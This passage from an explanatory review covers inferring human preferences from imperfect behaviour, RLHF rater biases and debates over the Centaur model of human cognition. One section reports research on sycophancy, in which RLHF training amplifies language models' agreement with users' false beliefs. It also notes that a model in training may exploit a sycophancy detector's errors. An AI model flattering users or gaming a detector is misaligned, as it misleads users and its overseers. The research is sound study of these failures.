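Watching her for longer makes the assistant more certain of the wrong answer, because the standard error of its estimate falls from about 0.2 after 100 choices to about 0.02 after 10,000. Assuming a different positive β doesn't help, because it changes only the size of the estimate and not its sign. The assistant can't discover its mistake by checking its predictions, because a difference of −1 predicts exactly what she does.

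Now suppose we describe the habit as a bonus of 2 that crisps get when she chooses, without making her enjoy them more. This model also predicts that she will take fruit 27% of the time, but it recovers the correct difference of 1. The two models' predictions differ only if something breaks the habit. If the office moves the snacks and she has to look for them, the first model still predicts fruit 27% of the time and the second predicts 73%. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't determine which model to use from behaviour alone. Between 2021 and 2024, several researchers studied how much harm using the wrong model does.

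### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure the harm of assuming the wrong model. Nobody knows a real person's reward function, so they couldn't have checked inferences about it. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part at a time of the equation that a perfect planner solves. Some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance events, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

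In 20 small random environments, a learner watched a planner take up to 30 actions and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. If the learner wrongly assumed that the planner was Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the actions and kept its initial guesses.

However, when the learner knew the planner's bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did. For example, a perfectly rational colleague always takes fruit, whether she values it 0.1 or 3 units above crisps. A Boltzmann-rational colleague with a β of 1 takes fruit 52% of the time if the difference is 0.1 and 95% if it is 3, so how often she takes crisps shows how strongly she prefers fruit.

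Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function she had, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information, out of the roughly 1.39 needed to identify the reward function with certainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The learner then gained 0.70 units, about as much as it would from ruling out two of the four reward functions.

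This helps only a learner that knows the driver is short-sighted, though it may not need to know exactly how short-sighted she is. In many of the random environments, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner did better even when it confused planning only a few steps ahead with giving too little weight to later rewards, which are both kinds of short-sightedness.

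### How fast the error grows

Approximate models may be good enough, but does improving a model always improve the inferred reward? *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the error in the inferred reward with the error in the model, measuring model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

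A discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observations, we can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and who would most probably have produced those observations, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

For the proof, suppose the learner has seen a driver press the pedal to 0.7312 of its range. We invent someone who behaves normally except that, if she has one particular reward function, she is vastly more likely to press the pedal almost exactly that far. The range of pedal positions affected is so narrow that her behaviour hardly differs from the model overall, but the one observation is now strong evidence for that reward function. Real people don't have biases tailored to the data someone happened to collect, and Hong and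 colleagues doubt that such cases arise in practice.

Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the assumed and the actual behaviour. The condition roughly means that if an action stops being preferred as the reward for something rises, it doesn't become preferred again as that reward rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make her choose vanilla. But they found a simple three-by-three grid where the condition fails, because going up is the best move when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

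The guarantee can also be very weak. For people with false beliefs about how their actions turn out, the bound on the divergence is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in their beliefs) / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks if it comes one step later. In one of the paper's test environments there are five actions, the largest reward is 3, γ is 0.98, and each move goes astray 30% of the time. If someone believes the figure is 29%, the error in her beliefs is 0.02, counting both the chance that is too low and the one that is too high. The bound is then 2 × 5 × 3 × 0.02 / 0.0004 = 1,500, which is far too large to be informative.

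In the experiments, the inferred reward was more accurate than the bounds guaranteed. Simulated people moved through a grid with lava to avoid, and could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop early at a place worth 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the model of their behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

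Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and had the learner infer where the landing pad was. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually mixed it into a model that assumed near-perfect play. The error fell smoothly as the assumed model became more like the players.

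This is the only one of these experiments to use real people's behaviour, and it is an easy case. The learner had to find a single number, the position of the pad. The players' goal of landing there was built into the learner, so it never had to infer whether somebody who kept crashing wanted to crash.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which errors are harmless. They treat a model of a person as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes a function f, while the person actually follows g. If her true reward function is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R that would produce the same policy under its own model:

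f(R) = g(R*)

The model is misspecified if f and g differ. Whether this matters depends on how close R has to be to R*. A lenient standard requires only that R and R* recommend the same best policies. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which is important if the best policy becomes unavailable. For example, an assistant that knows only that fruit is the best option won't know what to order instead when the fruit runs out.

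One of their theorems concerns a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. It is certain to meet the lenient standard if and only if, for every reward function, the person's policy π satisfies two conditions in every situation s:

π(a | s) > 0 for every action a  
argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a)

π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a, Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting as well as possible, and "argmax" means the action that maximizes a quantity. In words, she must have some chance of taking each action, and the action she takes most often must be the best one.

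So the model can be badly wrong about how often the colleague slips. If she took fruit 51% of the time, the assistant would estimate that fruit was worth only 0.04 more than crisps, when the true difference is 1, but it would still order fruit. If she took it only 27% of the time, her most frequent choice would no longer be the best one, and the guarantee would fail.

The paper gives similar results for two other common models. One assumes that people always choose optimally. The other, maximum causal entropy, assumes that they maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

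| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None (the order may be wrong even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best action is the most frequent and every action is possible | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

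None of the three tolerates an error in the discount rate or in how actions affect the environment. The 2023 paper suggested that a small error of this kind would do little damage, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this is not guaranteed.

As we saw, we could give the colleague extra points for entering the café and take them away when she leaves, without changing what she does. If her discount rate is 0.90 and she leaves one step later, a bonus of 900 for entering exactly cancels a penalty of 1,000 for leaving. A second woman who felt this bonus and penalty would therefore behave just like the colleague. But if the assistant assumes a discount rate of 0.89, it calculates that the bonus and penalty add 900 − 890 = 10 points in favour of going. Because the two women behave identically, the assistant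 attributes the same reward function to both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. If the bonus and penalty are large enough, the error can outweigh everything else either woman cares about, however close the assumed discount rate is to the real one.

A false assumption about the environment can have the same effect. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right might be equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. One person gets 1 point for any of these moves, while another loses 1 point for moving straight right but gets 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point from stepping right, so both do it. On a dry floor, where a step right always goes straight, the first person would gain a point from it and the second would lose one.

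Their 2024 paper measures the gap between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. The standard models can't guarantee a gap below 0.5 if the assumed discount rate or environment is even slightly wrong, or if the observed behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts. The simplest case is someone who is almost indifferent, since taking fruit 50.1% of the time and taking it 49.9% of the time imply opposite preferences.

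### Why the results look so different

Skalse and Abate think Hong and colleagues measured the wrong thing, because they compared reward functions using the ordinary distance between lists of numbers. Multiplying all the colleague's rewards by 1,000 would put them a huge distance from the originals, though she would want exactly the same things. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for fruit are very close, though they lead to different choices of snack. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues say little about when strong log-concavity holds and assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

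These are fair criticisms, but they don't explain why the experiments went well. Part of the answer may be that the learners had few reward functions to choose from. Chan and colleagues allowed 64 in their random environments, and Hong and colleagues left a single number unknown. Neither set of options included a reward function that gives a woman 900 points for entering the café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves. Skalse and Abate prove that such a person could exist, not that she is likely, and they accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. But anyone who does this has to be sure they haven't ruled out the true one.

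*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a wrong β is harmless, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. The paper then shows that if a reward function close to the person's own explains her behaviour, the learned reward will work about as well as that function in new environments. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, but not our colleague with her habit, because the reward function that explains her choices has the opposite sign from her own.

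Inattention may cause the same problem as habit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a driving task with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. It compares a model of drivers with limited attention to standard reward inference, which assumes that drivers notice everything. The standard method can account for the same driving by adding a reward for visiting ice, so it may model a driver who skids because she didn't see the ice as someone who enjoys skidding.

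### Models trained from human ratings

The most widespread use of reward inference today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses from a language model, a second model learns a reward function from their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The usual assumption about the raters is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1:

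P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, lists two ways in which raters violate the assumed model. Their preferences can be circular, like the committee's preferences among three job candidates, where the best the model could do is give all three the same reward. Raters also differ from each other. If 60% of them always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one, the model gives short answers a reward that is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4, as if everyone slightly preferred them. The survey reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal the mixture of raters behind them, and that researchers need rankings of at least three responses to identify it.

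Using many raters removes independent errors but not shared ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters who are distressed while they work. Suppose 80% of raters have no preference between two responses, and the other 20%, because of their distress, choose the first one 80% of the time. The first response then wins 56% of comparisons, and hiring more raters from the same pool won't change that. These numbers are invented and the paper's are only illustrative, so the size of the effect in real data is still unknown.

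Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong, from the raters' choices to the finished model. They look at comparisons between a response that endorses the user's false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the learned reward favours agreement, on average, exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response are positive.

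The reward can be higher for correction even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing there is dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correction.

Training then magnifies even a mild preference among the raters. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(k × reward), where k is how strongly the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a language model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40, which gives a reward difference of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If k is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement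 by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, and the trained model agrees about 76% of the time.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, they added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions, where X was wrong. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

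In these cases the reward model may be describing the raters accurately. The raters did prefer responses that agreed with the user, so Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure to model them. The mistake is to assume that the response people choose is the one that serves the user best. The colleague's assistant makes the same mistake when it orders crisps because it has perfectly predicted that she would choose them.

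They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. They prove that a suitable penalty is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, though they don't test it themselves. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a language model in training may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead tries to correct for the raters' mistakes by lowering β for comparisons that another language model judges to be biased. No positive β can reverse a preference, but a low β makes a comparison count for less. For example, if 75 biased comparisons count for 0.1 each and 25 sound ones for 0.9 each, the sound ones outweigh the biased ones by 22.5 to 7.5.

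The paper tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, with three biased labels for every correct one. A language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.8% after training with a fixed β of 1, and 67.6% after training with an adjustable β. With five biased labels for every correct one, the model trained with an adjustable β still answered correctly 53.5% of the time.

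These large gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. On the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, performance improved by over 80 percentage points. On four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, close to guessing, performance improved by at most 1 point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it sometimes got the direction backwards. The researchers generated the biased labels themselves for questions with known answers, whereas there is no known answer to whether the colleague really prefers fruit.

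### How accurate the model needs to be

An assistant can order the right snack even if its model of the person is quite inaccurate. In our example, the habit adds 2 to crisps and the true difference in favour of fruit is 1. If the assistant assumes a habit of strength h, it infers a difference of h − 1, so it orders the right snack for any h above 1, even if it thinks the habit is twice as strong as it is. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming the right kind of bias matters more than assuming the right amount. The assistant doesn't need to know how habits work in the brain, so a fairly crude as-if model would be enough.

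The model must include some account of the errors that push her choices in one direction. Such an error is harmless if it is smaller than the difference between the options, but if it is larger, the assistant does the opposite of what she wants. Random slips need much less care, because a wrong β changes only the scale. A designer with limited time should therefore worry less about estimating β than about whether habit, inattention or a wish to be agreeable is biasing her choices.

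The model of a person needs to be more accurate when a system optimises hard or acts in circumstances unlike those it learned in. An error that leads to one disappointing snack for the colleague could matter a great deal if the assistant also planned her meals for the next ten years. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned reward functions carefully and combining them with other sources of evidence, and Schwarzer and colleagues cite the same fragility as a reason to train on tasks where the rewards are known.

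Correcting for a bias that a person doesn't have does as much harm as ignoring a real one. Suppose a man at the next desk also takes fruit 27% of the time, but because he prefers crisps. An assistant that assumed everyone had a habit of strength 2 would be right about what the colleague wants but would wrongly order him fruit. Since his choices look exactly like hers, the assistant would need other evidence to serve them both, such as what each says or what each takes when the snacks have been moved.

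## Predicting people without describing their minds

The colleague and the man at the next desk take the same snacks, so an assistant that only had to predict what they take could use one model for both, without knowing which of them would rather have fruit. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of prediction on a very large scale with Centaur, a language model they trained on the records of psychology experiments. They hoped that a model able to predict people in many different experiments would be a step towards a single theory of the mind. Prospect theory, they point out, covers how people make choices but not how they learn, plan or explore.

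### How Centaur works

The researchers first gathered data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text and called the collection Psych-101. In one experiment, for example, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The text gives the rules and then, for each turn, the features of the tree, the key the person pressed and the points she got.

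They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on these texts. The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They kept these fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, 0.15% as many. A language model usually learns by predicting each next piece of a text, but this one learned only from its errors in predicting people's responses. Training took about five days on one processor.

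Centaur's builders had to decide only how to write the experiments down. They did not specify how people remember, weigh options or plan, whereas someone who builds a cognitive model has to decide, for example, whether people overweight small probabilities.

### What the scores mean

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood. For each choice, they took the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, and dropped the minus sign. They then averaged over all the choices.

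Suppose a model gives coffee a probability of 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, and the colleague orders coffee on both days. The scores are 0.11 and 0.69, and the average is 0.40. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that gave coffee a probability of 0.01 on a day when the colleague ordered it would score 4.6 for that day.

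Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the specialised cognitive models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the option the person chose a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Over 100 choices, Centaur's advantage of 0.12 per choice over the cognitive models makes the whole sequence about 160,000 times as probable under Centaur. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

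The comparison is a little unfair to the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, so a model of risky choice, for instance, had to treat cautious and reckless people as equally averse to losses. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur's input includes the earlier part of a person's session, so its predictions of her next choice can reflect some of her habits.

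The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task. In the standard version, people choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other, and then choose an alien who may give them treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another test added a third option to a task that had offered two. The last used logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

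| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the second test, the cognitive model did little better than assigning equal probability to the three options, which would score 1.10. Its parameters came from the experiment with two options and didn't work well with three. In the third test, Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did, but still not very well, typically giving the actual response a probability of about 19%. It also did well in six further experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

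Centaur could also help predict how long people took to choose. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain what to choose. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, against 77% for one based on the cognitive models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that we learn nothing new from this. The uncertainty comes from the probabilities Centaur assigns to the choices, so if Hick's law holds, any model that predicted choices well would also predict response times. That seems right. The result is a useful check on Centaur's probabilities, but it isn't evidence that anything in Centaur takes longer over a hard choice.

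### Predicting one choice and producing a whole sequence

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still be unable to behave like her. Suppose the colleague orders coffee every day for 50 days, then the café changes its beans and she orders tea for the next 50. The rule "she will have whatever she had yesterday" is right on 98 of the 99 days after the first. But if we start the rule with coffee and feed it its own predictions instead of her actual orders, it will predict coffee every day.

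Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, looked for this problem in Centaur. They don't require a model to work like a mind. AlphaFold, the system in their title, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how proteins fold, and they think a simulated participant could be just as useful to psychologists. But it would have to produce realistic behaviour without a real person's earlier choices to lean on. They tested this in three tasks:

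- In a reversal task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the two swapped. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it stuck with the old option to the end. Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more convincingly.
- In the horizon task, people have either one free choice or six. With six they explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it ran on its own the number of remaining choices didn't have the same effect.
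- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. This test wasn't in Centaur's training data. Centaur made many more errors than people do, and a specialised model was better both at predicting choices and at producing them.

The first result has a weakness, since the choices to predict came from a simple learning model instead of real people. The second seems to conflict with the original paper. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run on its own in the horizon task, and they reported that it earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored deliberately about as much as people did. The results may differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Someone who chooses well 50% of the time at first and 80% later has the same average as someone who chooses well 65% of the time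 throughout, but only the first has learned. That wouldn't explain the disagreement about exploration, though.

Binz and colleagues also had some success with the two-step task. Some people repeat whatever led to treasure, others work out which spaceship usually goes where, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture. So Centaur can sometimes generate human behaviour in addition to predicting it, but good predictions in a task don't guarantee that it will.

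### What happens without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend at all on what an experiment is about. Xie and Zhu had earlier removed crucial information from the instructions, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, and Centaur still predicted people much better than the cognitive models did. But Centaur might have inferred the missing information from the rest of the text, so Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which it did best and changed the text more drastically, in three ways.

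In one condition, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions and kept the description of each turn. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J, whatever else the text said. Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks in both conditions. In a third, they deleted everything except the keys that people had pressed, and Centaur still did better on two of the four tasks. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat a key or switch.

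The order to choose J is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Centaur's task is to predict a person rather than obey the text. If we read that someone had been ordered to press J every time but had pressed another key on half of her turns, we wouldn't confidently predict J for her next turn either. The condition with only key presses is stronger evidence, because nobody could work out from a string of letters that the experiment was about trees.

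However, Liu and Ding found that Centaur predicted people best with the original text on every task. So the instructions and descriptions affect its predictions, although Liu and Ding suggest that the original text may have helped partly because it resembled the training data. Centaur seems to use both the content of an experiment and the patterns in people's responses, and the patterns alone sometimes seem to be enough for it to predict people better than a cognitive model does.

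This matters most when an experimenter changes only the instructions. Suppose we tell half the people in the garden experiment that their points will go to charity. If Centaur mostly continues the pattern of earlier key presses, it will predict well in both groups, because those key presses already reflect any effect of the charity. But if we use it to predict, before running the experiment, whether the charity will make a difference, there are no key presses for it to continue.

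*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), by Mark Orr and others, gives a more general reason for caution. In the paper's thought experiment, an infallible demon compares what Centaur does in any two of the 160 experiments. The demon finds that Centaur always performs the same task, which is to continue a story about somebody in an experiment. On this view, the range of experiments Centaur covers is no evidence that it is a general model of the mind, because only the stories differ.

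Describing Centaur as continuing stories explains why a misleading instruction needn't change the prediction. The conclusion about generality depends on the level at which the demon looks. A computer's processor also goes through the same basic cycle whether it is playing chess or working out the payroll, but we would still say it runs two programs. Centaur might use different internal steps for a memory experiment and a gambling experiment. To find out, researchers would have to study what happens inside it, which the demon doesn't do.

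### Remembering 256 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur with simple changes to experiments and with absurd instructions, and report wildly implausible behaviour in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. O'Grady (2025) gives two examples in a news story for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. The group also got it to respond in 1 millisecond, far faster than any person can.

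In the first example, the digits are in Centaur's input, so recalling them is more like copying from a page than remembering. In the second, the response time is just another number in the text, as *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out, and doesn't measure how long anything took. But a good predictor of people still shouldn't give a response time of a millisecond, because nobody responds that fast.

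Nobody asks volunteers to remember 256 digits, and it would be reasonable to expect Centaur to predict people only in experiments that psychologists would actually run, if its users always knew when they had crossed that limit. They may not know when they are using Centaur to plan experiments, as Binz and colleagues suggest, for example to see which design would produce the largest effect or how many participants a study needs. A psychologist who used it to choose the length of a memory test could be badly misled. A theory on which short-term memory holds only a few items would help her avoid this mistake, even if it predicted individual answers less accurately.

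Bowers and colleagues also complain that the original tests were too easy. A model can predict thousands of choices very well on average and still miss the particular effects that psychologists use to decide between theories. Finally, they argue that even if Centaur behaved just like a person, it wouldn't explain anything. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one although the two work quite differently. This is the earlier dispute over whether a false mechanism can explain a choice, except that Centaur's builders didn't propose a mechanism.

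### Comparisons with the brain

Binz and colleagues did try to connect Centaur to brain activity. They scanned data from 94 people doing the two-step task and tried to predict activity in each brain region from the numbers inside Centaur as it read about the same choices. Centaur's numbers predicted it better than Llama's, and much better than the variables in a conventional cognitive model. In a second test, with five people who each read 1,000 sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was barely significant overall and not significant for any single layer of the network.

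Orr and colleagues think these results show only that Centaur and the brain both track the same task. The results came from fitting a separate statistical model for every person and every brain region, so the link between Centaur and the brain is very indirect. A written commentary on a football match would probably help predict brain activity in people watching it, because both would reflect the goals, even though the commentary doesn't resemble a brain. Centaur's results were better than Llama's, which shows that training on people's choices added some information that is also present in the brain, but not that Centaur processes it as people do.

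Orr and colleagues' broader complaint is that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce data in which they did. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicted human players in economic games much better than artificial ones, with 64% accuracy against 35%. But that was after Centaur had been trained on people, and Orr and colleagues are asking what the same method could have learned from other data. It seems it could have learned almost anything with a regular pattern.

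They also point out that nobody has given the written versions of these experiments to people. In one original experiment, participants saw colours on a screen and had to press a key for one colour but not the other. Centaur read sentences such as "You see colour1 and press nothing." People might respond quite differently to a page of such sentences, so it is unclear whether Centaur and the participants were doing the same experiment.

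Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure how far Centaur's workings differ from people's. They took four requirements from research on how people learn in the two-step task:

- updating the value of an option after each outcome
- combining the chance of reaching each planet with what it is worth
- remembering the first choice until the outcome arrives
- having a limited memory

They judged that Centaur meets only the third, so it scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scored 0.96 for matching human performance, 0.37 for generality and 0.42 overall.

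These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' choices. When they varied the weights by 30%, the overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51. The requirements also come from existing theories, so if those theories are wrong about people, Centaur gets a lower score for not matching them. The requirement of a limited memory still seems sound, and the 256-digit test suggests that Centaur fails it.

Da Pelo and colleagues then asked whether language models without Centaur's training could predict people as well as Centaur does. They gave five such models access to the rewards in the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far behind Centaur's 0.51. But the researchers couldn't see these models' probabilities and had to estimate them by asking for each choice 150 times, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. When they withheld the current turn's reward from two of the models,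 those models' scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as guessing. If the models could look up a turn's outcome while predicting its choices, they had an advantage that Centaur lacked. The experiment therefore does little to show that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

Binz and colleagues expected some hostility, recalling an old warning that a unified model might provoke an "attack of the killer bees" from researchers defending their own approaches. According to Orr and colleagues, the first draft of their paper presented Centaur as the first true unified model of cognition, but the published version was more cautious. It describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step.

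### Using a predictor to improve a theory

The paper gives one example of how that step might go. In an experiment on consumer choice, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Psychologists had proposed three strategies people might use, including counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently.

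Binz and colleagues first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of people's choices. In this explanation, people count the positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This strategy fitted the choices better than the three older strategies did, but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

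The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it, or so it appeared. They therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the second and third like product B. Counting gives A 1 point and B 2. The other strategy gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.75. If a person puts a weight of 0.9 on the second strategy and 0.1 on counting, the totals are

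A = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1  
B = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.875

So she chooses A, which the tie-breaking rule could not explain. The new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and unlike Centaur it is simple enough to understand.

A model that nobody understands is still useful for finding out whether a better theory is possible. The researchers used Centaur to see which choices were predictable, so they knew that these weren't just random slips and that a better theory was possible. Learning this would usually have taken a very large experiment, but they had fewer than 100 participants.

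But we can't tell from the result what people do when they choose. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of weighting and adding the ratings, but an average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In our example, we would get exactly the same totals by giving the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 and adding up. The new model beat an older one with different fixed weights, but no choice between products could show whether someone had combined two strategies or used this single set of weights. As with prospect theory and the priority heuristic, we would need other evidence, such as where people look.

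### Same score, different behaviour

The later paper *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much we can miss if we look only at how well someone does. Two of the four researchers, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, also co-authored Centaur. The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to AI agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each agent 50 times. The tasks covered memory, perception, planning and decisions, and included the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

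On 13 of the tasks, people and agents got similar scores. The researchers then looked at how both had gone about each task. In a gambling task, for instance, they measured how often a player stayed with an option after winning and left it after losing. In a picture puzzle, they recorded the order of the clicks. They trained a program to tell people from agents by these measures. Given a random person and a random agent, the program would rate the person as more likely to be human 88% of the time, averaged over the 13 tasks. With only the scores, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance.

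The 55% partly results from the researchers' choice of tasks with similar scores, so the 88% is the important result. On the other 17 tasks, where scores differed, the program reached 87% with the detailed measures and 80% with the scores alone. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with an obvious interest in such methods. The agents used 2025 models that companies have since replaced.

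Rmus and colleagues then tested Centaur on three tasks that they could put into words, including the gambling task and the card sorting test. For each measure, they calculated Centaur's distance from people as the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread. Centaur's average distance was 0.44, and the three agents' were between 1.07 and 1.65. The program classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, and at most 20% of any agent's. So training on millions of choices made Centaur's behaviour more human in its details, as well as improving its predictions.

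The researchers also trained other language models on these three tasks in two ways. One taught them to copy people's individual actions. The other added a penalty whenever the overall pattern of a run differed from the human average. For example, if people repeat their last choice 40% of the time, with a typical spread of 10 percentage points, a model that repeats it 60% of the time is two spreads above the average, and the penalty is 2² = 4.

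| Runs that passed as human | Copying actions | Matching patterns as well |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same measures | 42% | 66% |
| Same task, measures left out of training | 34% | 39% |
| A different task | 17% | 20% |

Matching the patterns helped a lot on the measures the models had trained on, but very little elsewhere. The models had learned to repeat choices about as often as people do, without learning whatever makes people repeat them. A realist about the mind would expect this, because if the same memory and habits shape what someone does in many tasks, a model that captured them should do better in all of them.

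However, everything Rmus and colleagues call "process" is behaviour, because they measured clicks and choices rather than thoughts. A model that matched people on every such measure in every task might still work quite differently inside, although it would be harder to say why the difference mattered for predicting them.

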